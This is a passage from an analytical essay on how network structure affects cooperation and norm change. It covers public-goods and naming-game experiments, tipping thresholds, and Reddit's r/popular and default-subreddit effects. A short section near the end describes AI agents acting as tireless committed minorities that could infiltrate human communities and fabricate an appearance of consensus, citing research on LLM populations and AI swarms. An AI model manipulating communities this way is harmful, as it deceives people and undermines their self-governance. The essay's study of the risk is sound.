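A separate body of theory predicts when a fixed network should help. It assumes that people tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Suppose that a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour and gives each of them a benefit b, and that everyone has k neighbours. Cooperation can then persist if:

b/c > k

In a simple example, people are arranged in a ring and each has two neighbours. Cooperating costs 10 points per neighbour and gives each neighbour 60, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 6, well above the number of neighbours, 2. Cooperators fill one half of the ring and defectors the other, so only people at the border see both kinds of behaviour. A cooperator at the border has a cooperating neighbour who earns 100 (two benefits of 60, minus a cost of 20) and a defecting neighbour who earns 60. A defector at the border has a cooperating neighbour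 who earns 40 and a defecting neighbour who earns nothing. Both see their cooperating neighbour earn more, so the cooperating half tends to grow. If the benefit is 20 instead, the ratio is exactly 2 and the neighbours' earnings are tied, at 20 each for the cooperator's neighbours and 0 each for the defector's.

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, tested the rule on rings. In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a ratio of 6. Some kept the same neighbours, while others moved to a random position every round. Cooperation stayed steady among those with fixed neighbours and declined among the others. The published regression results imply cooperation rates of about 76% and 58%, respectively, in the second half of the game.

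The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for games of 15 rounds, with about 24 players in each. Rand and colleagues tested ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours, for nine conditions in total. Three conditions satisfy the rule: a ratio of 4 with two neighbours, and a ratio of 6 with two or four. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in those three and kept falling in the other six. By the last round, cooperation was about 53% where the rule held and 36% where it didn't. When players changed position every round, cooperation was about 42% even though the ratio was high enough.

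Conditions that satisfy the rule also have higher ratios on average, and people may cooperate more when cooperating does more good. After Rand and colleagues accounted for this, the difference in cooperation in the last round was only just significant (p = 0.047), but the evidence for a difference in how fast cooperation declined was stronger (p = 0.004).

The rule could explain the null result of Suri and Watts, whose players had five neighbours each. Rand and colleagues put the ratio in that game at 2.67, while the payoff formula gives about 3.3 with five neighbours. Both figures are too low for cooperation to last under the rule. The rule doesn't explain the result of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, whose payoffs correspond to a ratio of 5.67 with four neighbours on the grid. Cooperation should have lasted there, but it did not. Rand and colleagues answer that each network had only one run,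 and that the players were high-school students who may have experimented more. Random switches to defection do break up groups of cooperators, and in theory they raise the ratio needed, but Rand and colleagues offered this explanation after the results were known.

The rule depends on how many contacts people have, not on whether those contacts know each other. On a ring, the clustering coefficient is zero with two neighbours each, 0.5 with four and 0.6 with six. Clustering therefore rose across these conditions while the rule made cooperation harder to sustain, and the students who cooperated steadily were on a network with no triangles. Rand and colleagues use "clustering" to mean that cooperators end up next to other cooperators. Their experiments are good evidence that keeping the same neighbours can help, but they don't test Spencer's claim.

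The rule also does not imply that a feed harms cooperation simply by adding contacts. Multiplying both sides by c gives b > k × c, so one neighbour's gain must exceed the cooperator's total cost. In these games that total rises with every neighbour, but reporting a fix on a repair forum takes ten minutes whether five people read it or five thousand. Extra readers therefore don't change the condition, which is that a single reader must gain more than the writer loses by spending those ten minutes.

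Rand and colleagues also suggest that people may cooperate as long as they don't lose by it. With a ratio of 6, a person breaks even if one in six neighbours cooperates, a threshold of about 0.17. At thresholds that low, clustering gives little or no protection in Spencer's model either. If players do think this way, the games with the most durable cooperation are poor tests of the effect Spencer describes.

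### Networks that players can change

In all these games, players can respond to a defector only by defecting too, which also hurts every cooperating neighbour. In most online communities, members can respond more precisely by unfollowing the person or no longer helping them.

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) let players change who their neighbours were. Groups of about 20 players started on random networks, with roughly four neighbours per player. A cooperator paid 50 points per neighbour and gave each of them 100, a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 2. After each round, the computer picked some pairs of players at random, told one player in each pair what the other had just done, and let that player make or cut the tie between them. Cooperation declined when the computer picked no pairs or 10% of pairs each round,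 but held steady when it picked 30%. Players cut ties with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators.

More opportunities to change ties do not always help sustain cooperation. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) used the same payoffs with 1,529 people in 90 networks, and varied the share of pairs that could change their ties each round from 0% to 100%. About 65% of players cooperated at first, and cooperation lasted best when that share was 70%.

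At low rates, players had few ties and accepted almost anyone, so cooperators gradually acquired defecting neighbours and gave up. At very high rates, defectors attached themselves to cooperators faster than cooperators could get rid of them. Cooperators cut these ties faster than defectors made new ones only at rates between 70% and 90%. Shirado and colleagues consider the existence of a peak in cooperation more important than its position. This seems right, since cooperation declined in their games at 30%, the rate that had sustained it in 2011. The 2011 games had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so they lasted five rounds on average, while the later ones lasted 15. The peak may also depend on the rule that either player could create a tie without the other's consent. Following on X works this way, but a Facebook friendship needs both people to agree.

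The kind of mobility people have also matters. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let players move around a grid instead of choosing partners, and found that this mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Groups of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds because those at the edge stopped tolerating neighboring defectors.

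These results suggest that new ties do not always weaken a norm. In Spencer's model, rewiring replaces a neighbour with someone drawn at random, whereas in the games where changing ties helped, players knew how a person had just behaved before deciding whether to connect. A recommendation algorithm chooses people or posts by predicted engagement, which may be unrelated to a stranger's record of cooperation. An account suggestion that showed how someone behaves in their own community would be closer to the successful games.

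Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2019), in *Strong Links Promote the Emergence of Cooperative Elites*, found experimentally that strong ties increased cooperation by letting a close-knit group of cooperators form. If cooperators seek each other out in this way, the close ties among a forum's helpful regulars may be partly a result of their cooperation. Someone who saw only the finished network could easily credit those ties for the good behaviour.

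### Whether defection spreads more easily

Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, reanalysed the 2011 data to see how players responded to their neighbours. Cooperation and defection both spread when ties were fixed or changed slowly, but defection spread more strongly. Across all the conditions, a cooperator whose neighbours had all just defected had about 15 times the odds of switching to defection as one whose neighbours had all cooperated. A defector whose neighbours had all just cooperated had only about 3.5 times the odds of switching to cooperation as one whose neighbours had all defected.

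When 30% of pairs came up for review, defection spread from the beginning, while cooperation did not spread until about the fifth round. Defectors were still fairly likely to start cooperating in the early rounds, whatever their neighbours did, apparently because they hoped to attract better partners. Once players were forming few new ties, they began to respond to the cooperators around them. Jordan and colleagues suggest that defection kept spreading because people will retaliate against unfair treatment even when it leaves them worse off.

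Suri and Watts had found a more even balance, with people about as likely to raise their contributions beside generous neighbours as to lower them beside stingy ones. Their evidence is cleaner in one respect, because they controlled the computer players' behaviour, while Jordan and colleagues observed neighbours who had already influenced each other. The games also differed. Suri and Watts let players contribute anything from 0 to 10, while players in Jordan and colleagues' game could only cooperate or defect. Defection may well spread more easily than cooperation, but the size of the difference probably depends on the game.

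Cooperation may also depend on whether players can see each other's earnings. Jordan and colleagues point to three earlier experiments on fixed networks in which defection spread but cooperation did not. Players in those experiments could see that defectors earned more, which may have discouraged them from cooperating. Rand and colleagues suggested in 2014 that visible earnings could instead help cooperation where cooperators earn well, because people have to see those earnings before they can copy the cooperators. On social media, likes and follower counts make some rewards visible. If posts that break a norm get the most likes, displaying the counts could weaken the norm even among people who mostly see others follow it.

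### From paid games to online communities

Suri and Watts spent only about $1.50 per player per game. Players contributed similar amounts whether a point was worth 1 cent or half a cent, and they behaved much like players in a laboratory study, so they weren't just clicking at random. But comparing two tiny payments doesn't show how people behave when they could lose a livelihood or a friendship. Spencer wonders whether low stakes increase the number of players who always cooperate or always defect, which would hide an effect of clustering that exists elsewhere.

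The bigger problem is that these games begin without an established norm. Strangers meet, a third or more of them often defect in the first round, and the experimenter tracks their choices over the next 10 to 50 rounds. Spencer's model starts with a norm that everyone follows. Results from a group's first ten minutes together are therefore better evidence of how cooperation starts than of how a settled custom ends. A fairer test would first let a group build up a high level of cooperation, then introduce defectors, and then compare networks.

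Players in these experiments also can't talk, recognise each other from previous years or call in a moderator. David-Barrett's gossip model suggests that clustering should matter more once people have reputations, but the experimental support is weak. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 156 people played two-person games in groups of six. Some players learned only the results of their own games, while others learned the results of every game in the group. The extra information did not increase cooperation. Knowing how someone treated others may do little unless players can also discuss it and agree on how to respond.

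The games are most informative about how individuals respond. People adjust to the behaviour they observe in others, and they leave defectors when they can. This supports the first premise of the concern about feeds, that observation helps to maintain norms. The games give much less support to the claim that clustering protects norms, because the most direct test found no effect and Spencer's explanation for that result has yet to be tested in its own experiment. None of the games put a ranking system between the players, so they can't show how much a stranger's post influences people compared with a neighbour's behaviour.

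The experiments also all use games in which defecting pays. With many community norms, people gain nothing by defecting. If everyone on a forum begins a title with the model number of the broken machine, someone who leaves it out only makes their thread harder to find. Suri and Watts note that network structure often made a dramatic difference in other kinds of experiment, including some where players had to reach agreement. When players need to agree, one person's change gives the next a direct reason to follow, so a change can spread much further than generosity did in Suri and Watts's experiments.

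## How large a minority overturns a settled convention

When people mainly want to match each other, a committed minority, meaning people who keep to one behaviour whatever the others do, can sometimes change what everyone does. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that a committed minority of about a quarter of a group was enough to replace the group's agreed name for a picture. Norms that carry penalties or mark people's loyalties are harder to overturn. The result also depends on the minority persisting, which a crowd sent by a feed may not do.

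### A name for a face

The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a person throughout the game. In each round the computer paired players at random, and both typed a name for the person. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw what their partner had typed, but not who the partner was.

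Every group soon agreed on a name. The confederates, who worked for the researchers, then all began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the game ended.

In five groups, confederates made up roughly 15% to 21% of the players, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%. Between 72% and 100% of the other players took up the new name when the share was 25% to 27%, and all of them did at 31%. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't. In a group of 24, for instance, going from five confederates to six raises their share from 21% to 25%.

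Only ten groups were tested, and none had a minority share between 21% and 25%. The case for a sharp tipping point depends partly on the model that the researchers used to predict it.

### Why a quarter can be enough

When a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, a player who keeps typing the old one matches about three times in four and earns an average of 5 cents a round, while a player who switches loses an average of 5 cents. Anyone who could see the whole group would therefore keep typing the old name.

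Players see only the names their recent partners typed. In the model, each uncommitted player remembers the last 12 of these names and uses the more common one. Centola and colleagues took the figure of 12 from an earlier experiment. With memories of about that length, the model correctly predicted 80% of players' choices in the new experiment.

A rough calculation shows how the change starts. Suppose 25% of players are committed to the new name and everyone else still uses the old one. By the binomial formula, an uncommitted player has a 1.4% chance of having met the new name at least seven times in the last 12 rounds, and a 4.0% chance of having met each name six times. If half of those with ties switch, 3.4% of uncommitted players now use the new name. This raises the new name's share of all names typed from 25% to 27.6%, which makes such majorities more likely. Repeating the calculation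 with this share gives 5.4% of uncommitted players using the new name, which brings its share to 29.0%. The rise continues until nearly everyone has switched.

If only 21% are committed, the same steps level off with about 23% of all players using the new name, including about 2% of the uncommitted players at any one time. The threshold in this approximation is 24.2%, the same as Centola and colleagues found in simulations of 1,000 to 100,000 people. Group size has little effect on the threshold, but in small groups chance makes the outcome uncertain for minorities of between 20% and 30%.

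Memory matters much more. A run of unusual partners is less likely to mislead someone who remembers more of them, so the minority has to be larger. It must exceed 10% when people remember four encounters and reach 40% when they remember 100. The regulars of an old forum, who have read thousands of threads, may be closer to the 40% case than the players were.

The size of the minority needed also depends on which name people prefer. In the simulations, a minority of less than 10% could win if everyone else got twice as much from agreeing on the new name as on the old. A minority could still win when the old name was worth twice as much to everyone else, but it had to be larger.

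The experiment can't show whether clustering protects a convention, because anyone in a group could meet anyone else. In simulations of sparser networks, the tipping point fell slightly but stayed above 20%. But those networks were random, so they had little clustering.

### Penalties and loyalties

A name for a photograph is a convention, which people follow because they expect others to. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) distinguishes conventions from social norms, which also rest on approval and the threat of sanctions. Nobody in the naming game thought "Mary" was wrong, and the first people to use it did not need courage because they were confederates following instructions.

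Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, built a game in which a group could change its convention only if someone moved first. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each round, players met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then the payoffs changed for one player after another, as all of them knew, until everyone earned more from green. Partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty. Each player's penalty rose with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first to leave blue paid the most.

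The researchers calculated the share of people who must have left blue before leaving pays even for someone who expects to influence nobody:

tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (extra earnings from the preferred colour ÷ largest penalty)

The threshold falls from 43% to 30% as the extra earnings rise from 14% to 40% of the largest penalty. The researchers predicted that groups would switch from blue when the threshold was below about 35% and stay with blue when it was higher.

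| Version of the game | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
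| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

In the baseline groups, everyone came to prefer green and knew that the others did too, yet every group stayed with blue, so a norm can persist after everyone has stopped wanting it. According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a column by the same researchers, the share who tried green never rose above 20% in any of these groups. Players who could set the penalty themselves made it stricter over time, apparently to avoid the losses that occur when only some players switch.

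The last two rows are relevant to any medium that shows a community what its members think or do. When people learned together what the others preferred, that was usually enough to bring change, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Faster news of what others were *doing* set off a rapid change in one group, but in the rest people made fewer attempts at change than in the baseline, probably because would-be leaders saw at once that hardly anyone was following. A feed that shows members more of each other's conduct could entrench a norm in the same way.

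These thresholds are not directly comparable with the 25% in the naming game. Centola and colleagues counted people who would never give up, whereas Andreoni and colleagues calculated the point at which following others becomes worthwhile. Still, the comparison suggests that a penalty for going first can keep a norm in place long after a convention without such a penalty would have changed.

Loyalty can stop a group from changing its convention even when its members would earn more by switching. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, ran a matching game with about 800 Americans around the 2020 presidential election. Each group of 12 contained only Democrats or only Republicans. In some groups the two options were the symbols @ and #, and in the others they were pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump. The pictures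 did not affect the payments.

Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payments for a random half of its members so that they earned most from the other option whatever their partners did. With the neutral symbols, the new option spread well beyond the people whose payments had changed. On average, adoption rose 69% of the way from half the group to the whole group, which implies that about 85% of players ended up on the new option. With the political pictures, it did not spread beyond the people whose payments had changed. Some people switched for the money, others would not choose the opposing candidate's picture, and the groups kept losing money because their members failed to match.

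The same pictures had initially helped the groups agree quickly. Many community norms are probably both easy to learn and hard to change because they express who "we" are. A stranger's example may then have less effect if members see the stranger as part of a rival group.

### From 0.3% to 40%

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. Earlier estimates for women's influence in organisations ranged from 30% to 40%, while an earlier model similar to theirs, but with a different rule for choosing names, gave a critical share of 10%. Andrighetto and Vriens cite another theoretical estimate, of 3%.

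Ferraz de Arruda, Petri and colleagues (2023), in *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs*, quote an even lower figure, 0.3%, for changes in English and Spanish usage. They suggest that small groups can each have a high threshold while the population as a whole has a low one, because the groups overlap. For example, suppose 1,000 people belong to overlapping groups of ten, and a group changes once three of its members have. Three committed people convert their own group. If three members of that group also belong to the next one, it changes too, and so on, so that 0.3% of the population can in principle convert everyone.

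A percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which group it refers to. A quarter might be eight people in a small forum or hundreds of millions on a platform. If overlap works as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues propose, a community's exposure depends less on the number of outsiders than on how many of its own members also belong to groups that have already changed their convention.

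Whether a minority can tip a group also depends on how much individual thresholds vary. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, people join in once enough of the whole crowd has. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, describe 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. One instigator can set off everyone only if the standard deviation is at least 12.2, since otherwise too few people are willing to go second or third. Their own model adds people who will always act and people who never will, so a change can stop partway. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) uses another threshold model and concludes that the same intervention can tip a population, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on people's preferences and costs.

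### How clustering shelters a norm and spreads its rival

The minority's position in the network matters as well as its size when the behaviour is a complex contagion, which spreads through contact with several different people rather than repeated exposure to one. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, contrast such behaviour with simple contagions such as colds and football scores, which one contact can pass on. Hearing a strange story five times from one friend is less convincing than hearing it from five friends. People may also wait for several others because joining a strike alone is pointless, or because a new fashion looks ridiculous until enough people wear it.

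A behaviour that people adopt only after several of their contacts have needs what Centola and Macy call a wide bridge, meaning several ties between the same two neighbourhoods. In a large ring, for example, each person might be tied to the two nearest people on either side and adopt a behaviour once two contacts have. A single tie across the ring could spread a cold to the far side, but not this behaviour. It takes two ties to convert one person there, and a third to help that person convert a neighbour. If people need *a* adopters among their contacts, the bridge needs *a* × (*a* + 1) ÷ 2 ties, which is six ties for three adopters and ten for four.

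Random rewiring rarely puts that many ties in the same place, and it removes local ties through which the behaviour was spreading. In simulations on a grid of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each, moderate rewiring could speed up a complex contagion with a low threshold. Beyond a critical amount of rewiring, the behaviour could no longer spread through the network.

It is therefore hard for such a behaviour to enter a close-knit community joined to the outside only by scattered single ties. But once a few neighbours have adopted it, the same triangles of ties that kept it out help it spread between members. This structure protects any norm the community already has, whether that is a forum's habit of reporting fixes or a village's restrictions on women's travel.

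The evidence for fast spread inside clustered networks comes from *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010). Centola assigned 1,528 people to networks of 98 to 144 members and gave each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In half of the networks, a person's buddies were often buddies with each other, and in the other half the ties were random. One person in each network sent the first invitations to join a health forum, and whenever someone joined, their buddies received an email about it.

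After three weeks, 54% of people in the clustered networks had joined, compared with 38% in the random ones, and the behaviour had spread more than four times as fast. People were significantly more likely to join after a second email than after only one, and a third increased the likelihood a little more. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one email ever returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

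The networks differed only in structure, so this is strong evidence that clustering can help a behaviour spread. But the behaviour always started inside the network, so the experiment didn't test whether clustering keeps out behaviour from elsewhere. Joining was also free and broke no rule. Centola expects reinforcement to matter more for harder or riskier behaviour, which is plausible, though disapproval from the same close contacts could stop a new behaviour early.

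Many people in the experiment joined after a single email. In the model by Eckles and colleagues, this kind of adoption below the usual threshold allows long ties to speed up a contagion, and they conclude that anyone who wants a behaviour to spread should encourage long ties. The networks in the experiment may have been too small for long ties to help much.

A feed resembles a single long tie when it shows forty clips by one performer, but not when it shows forty strangers doing the same thing, because each stranger is a separate source. *Complex contagions* (2022) notes that wide bridges need not be local and can form among large networks of peers on sites like Facebook. A feed that keeps showing similar clips by different people might act as a wide bridge without creating any ties, provided viewers treat the strangers as peers.

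### Whether a crowd from a feed counts

The naming game result may not apply to visitors who arrive through a viral post. If 100 of them start posting in a forum with 300 active members, they make up a quarter of the people posting, the same share that overturned the convention in the game. But the confederates in the game all pushed the same name, met the other players repeatedly, and never switched. Most visitors follow whatever habits they arrived with, and most soon leave.

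In the model, the outcome depends heavily on how long the committed minority stays. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, minorities of between 25% and 30% were not certain to win within 45 rounds, the average length of the real games. After 20 rounds, even a minority of 50% had not converted everyone. If the committed players left while most of the others still used the old name, the remaining players would again remember mostly that name, and the convention would recover. Counts of newcomers on Reddit give some idea of how long real crowds stay.

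A steady stream of short-term visitors could have the same effect as a committed minority, because people in the model respond to the share of encounters in which they meet the new behaviour. If new visitors who never report back arrive at a repair forum every week, members may find a quarter of threads unfinished for months, even though no visitor stays for more than a day. Real members might discount what newcomers do, and the forum could encourage this by labelling new accounts.

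The experiment applies less directly to content that members watch elsewhere. Players switched names because they lost money whenever they failed to match a partner, but viewers face no such penalty for failing to match a stranger in a video.

### Accounts that never give up

Some online minorities are as persistent as the confederates. Centola and colleagues point to research on the "50 Cent Party", people the Chinese government reportedly rewards for posing as ordinary users on sites such as Weibo and steering the conversation. AI agents could do this more cheaply, since they can post the same message for months without getting bored or changing their minds.

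In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a version of the naming game with one another. The models settled on shared names without central direction, and committed minorities of agents could then overturn those names. The experiment included no human players, so it did not measure how people would respond.

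Claims about people are still largely forecasts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn that coordinated AI accounts could infiltrate communities and fabricate the appearance of consensus. The naming game makes this seem plausible, because a very simple program could have done what its confederates did, which was to type one word repeatedly to partners who couldn't identify them. But members of a real forum can read an account's history, ask it questions and compare notes about it. Testing the forecast would therefore require putting AI accounts into human groups that can talk and remember, and measuring how many accounts it takes to change what the members do.

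## Reddit communities on the site's front page

Reddit offers the most direct evidence of what happens when an algorithm shows a community with its own rules to millions of outsiders. For years, the site ranked its busiest posts on a front page that was the same for everyone, so researchers could record which posts appeared there and what followed. These posts drew large but brief surges of visitors, and rule-breaking seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the number of comments. Communities that took in newcomers for years also did well on the available measures, although these don't show whether long-standing members changed their behaviour. Reddit is now moving from the shared front page to personalised feeds, which may make the surges smaller but will make it harder to tell where the visitors came from.

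### Subreddits, moderators and two shared feeds

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, each on a single subject, with names such as r/Books. Anyone can read most of them, and usually comment, without joining. Volunteer moderators set each subreddit's rules, in addition to Reddit's own, and remove posts and comments that break them. Readers vote comments up or down, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. A newcomer can learn a subreddit's norms by noticing which comments score well and which are removed.

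People who join a subreddit see its posts in their home feed. Reddit also ran two feeds of popular posts from across the site. One was r/all, which had few filters. The other is r/popular, which Reddit launched in 2017 as the default page for visitors who weren't logged in, according to the reference site Mythos.

*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes r/popular as a list ranked by a "hot" score, which probably depends on a post's age, its votes and how fast comments arrive. The list leaves out some subreddits, particularly those with adult content. Unlike X's main feed, r/popular ranks posts by how people have already responded to them, without predicting what each reader will do, and everyone sees the same order.

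### Half a day on r/popular

*Understanding Community Resilience* (Chan, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,306 posts that reached r/popular from 1,320 subreddits. On average, these posts had 45 times as many comments, 42 times as many removed comments and 70 times as many newcomers as other posts from the same subreddits.

Suppose an ordinary post gets 20 comments, one of which the moderators remove, and attracts five newcomers. At these multiples, a post on r/popular gets 900 comments, of which the moderators remove 42, and attracts 350 newcomers. The number of newcomers per comment rises from 0.25 to about 0.39, but the share of comments removed barely changes, from 5% to 4.7%. So a much less experienced crowd had no larger share of its comments removed than the usual commenters did.

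This is some evidence against the fear that visitors from the front page ignore local rules. But removals depend on moderators as well as commenters. If 90 of the 900 comments broke the rules and overworked moderators found only 42, the figures would look the same. Moderators might also be stricter with a crowd, which would make the crowd look worse than it was. And breaking many norms never leads to a removal. A moderator of a repair forum, for example, is unlikely to delete a thread because the person who asked for help didn't report the fix.

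Even if the removal rate stays constant, the removals are a burden on volunteers. In the example, volunteers who usually remove one comment from a thread have to find 42 to remove among 900.

The multiples also don't measure how much of the increase came from the feed. Posts reach r/popular because they are already attracting votes and comments, so they would have received more of both than ordinary posts anyway. They probably differ in subject too. A photograph that anyone can enjoy has a better chance of reaching r/popular than a technical question, and people commenting on it may have fewer rules to break.

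The surge was much smaller across a whole subreddit, where the median peak increase in the comment rate was 85%. The effects lasted about 12 hours, which is short compared with how long a committed minority must persist to overturn a convention. Some newcomers may have returned later, but apparently too few to keep the comment rate noticeably higher.

The effects were shorter and milder in subreddits with stricter moderation and in those whose posts had reached r/popular before. Moderators may learn from one crowd how to handle the next. But subreddits that often reach r/popular are probably also larger, and size alone might make a crowd easier to absorb. Stricter subreddits could also have other strengths, such as more moderators.

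A brief influx of visitors might still have a lasting effect by changing how the member who attracted them posts. *Effect of Popularity Shocks on User Behavior* reports that people who go viral then post more often and make their posts more like the one that succeeded. If r/popular favours jokes, a subreddit's most active authors may keep posting jokes long after the visitors have left, a change that counts of comments and removals would not show.

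### More comments of every kind

Chan and colleagues audited r/popular to test whether a higher position there leads to worse behaviour. They recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023, then analysed a random sample of 10,000. The sampled posts stayed in the top 100 for about six hours on average. They counted a comment as undesired if someone had removed it or if a language model trained to detect toxicity flagged it. On a typical post, about 19% of comments were undesired.

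The researchers compared posts that climbed the list with posts that didn't, matching them on age, title, rank, comment rate and other features. The table shows how many more comments the climbing posts received before the next recording, about two minutes later.

| Movement on r/popular | All comments | Undesired comments |
|---|---|---|
| Up at least one place | +8.0% | +8.7% |
| Up at least five places | +10.2% | +10.7% |

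Climbing in rank had no significant effect on the share of comments that were undesired. An earlier version of the audit (2025), which lacked the matched comparison, stressed that this share was higher for posts at the top than for those lower down. The published version still shows a slight difference, but the matched comparison suggests that rank doesn't cause it.

The audit partly addresses the concern about overworked moderators, because the toxicity model detects rude comments that moderators missed, but the model can't detect a polite comment that breaks a local rule. The audit also compares higher positions on r/popular with lower ones, so it doesn't show how the same threads would have gone if they had never reached the feed.

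The comments already in a thread predicted what followed better than the thread's rank did. Threads with twice the share of undesired comments later received about 84% more undesired comments and about 14% fewer other comments. People may follow the behavior they see, as conditional cooperators would. If so, moderators could prevent many of the undesired comments by acting early. But a heated subject could produce the same pattern by provoking each reader separately.

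Comments also help to keep a post on the front page. Receiving at least 24 comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of being in the top ten at the next recording by about 28%, compared with similar posts that received 11 or fewer. A long argument can therefore keep a post visible through the number of comments it produces. There was little evidence that undesired comments in themselves improved a post's position on r/popular. A very high share of them raised the odds of being in the top ten by about 13%, but made no clear difference to a post's chance of being in the top 25 or top 50, or to whether it moved up or down.

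The typical post in the audit came from a subreddit with about 3.4 million subscribers. Few forums that large are local communities whose members mostly deal with one another. A repair forum with 300 regulars might fare quite differently.

A post's position on the list affects how many outsiders it attracts. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users ten-post screenshots of r/popular and asked them to choose one to three posts they would like to read. Different people saw the same post in different positions. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth cut the odds that a person chose it by about 40%. If 20% of people would choose it at the top, about 13% would choose it lower down. Participants rarely said that position had influenced them.

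A post's position made no difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought it was. Vote and comment counts didn't significantly affect their choices or opinions either. This suggests that the front page directs attention without persuading people that the posts are good, which is relevant to the idea that readers copy whatever a feed shows to be popular. However, all the posts were popular, so the counts gave participants little basis for choosing between them, and nobody had to decide how to behave.

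### When the newcomers keep coming

A crowd that leaves within a day is a fairly mild test of a community's norms. Before r/popular, Reddit automatically subscribed every new user to a set of default subreddits. In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 45 million comments from ten subreddits that became defaults in July 2013 or May 2014. One of them, r/NotTheOnion, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to over 3 million in a year. Reddit's staff typically chose the defaults, so the sudden growth had a cause outside the community.

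Lin and colleagues compared the year before the change with the next six months and the year after that. The average comment score fell by about 0.35 points in the first six months, then rose to about 0.30 points above its original level. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer. Discussion topics did not become more like those on the rest of Reddit.

The recovery in scores is weaker evidence than it looks. A comment's score is a total, so it can rise because more people are voting. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that newcomers might have outvoted unhappy old members. Scores also rose steadily at r/Facepalm, a subreddit of similar size that never became a default, so part of the recovery may reflect a trend across Reddit. But r/Facepalm had no major dip, which makes it more likely that newcomers caused the dip in the subreddits that became defaults.

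Selection is another problem, because Reddit presumably chose subreddits that were doing well and had wide appeal. A specialised forum might have coped less easily with being on the front page.

Growth led people to concentrate their comments on a smaller share of each subreddit's posts. This is different from network clustering and might even weaken reputation, because regulars are less likely to run into someone they know in a crowded thread than in a quiet one, but Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

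To explain why some of the subreddits kept growing while others levelled off, they suggest a simple model:

active users next month = (1 − p) × (active users this month) + c

In the model, a share p of users leaves each month and c new ones arrive, so the total settles at c ÷ p. The model can also show why the disruption might be temporary. Suppose a subreddit has 10,000 active users, loses 10% of them each month and gains 1,000. It then becomes a default, and monthly arrivals jump to 5,000.

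| Months after the change | Active users | Share who arrived that month |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 14,000 | 36% |
| 3 | 20,840 | 24% |
| 6 | 28,742 | 17% |
| 12 | 38,703 | 13% |
| Eventually | 50,000 | 10% |

The subreddit ends up five times as large, but its share of newcomers returns to the starting level. The first few months are the hardest, which fits the timing of the dip in scores. This assumes that people who stay learn the local norms within a month, and that newcomers are no more likely to leave than anyone else. Real newcomers probably leave sooner, which would keep their share higher throughout.

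### Eternal September and the subreddit that prepared for it

The best-known story of newcomers ruining a community comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Every September, new university students gained access and annoyed the regulars until they learned the customs or left. According to Lin and colleagues, America Online then gave all its members access in September 1993, and the newcomers permanently overwhelmed the groups. People still call this the Eternal September.

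In the calculation above, the share of newcomers falls back only because arrivals level off at 5,000 a month. If arrivals keep increasing, as they probably did on Usenet while the internet was growing, newcomers can remain a large share for years. Most Usenet groups also had no moderators, and readers couldn't hide a bad message by voting it down.

r/NoSleep, a subreddit for horror fiction, became a default in May 2014 and seems to have avoided the same fate. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed people who took part in it and concluded that it survived without major incident. They credit its well-coordinated moderators, the sense of community that led ordinary members to help with enforcement, and software that limited the harm from violations.

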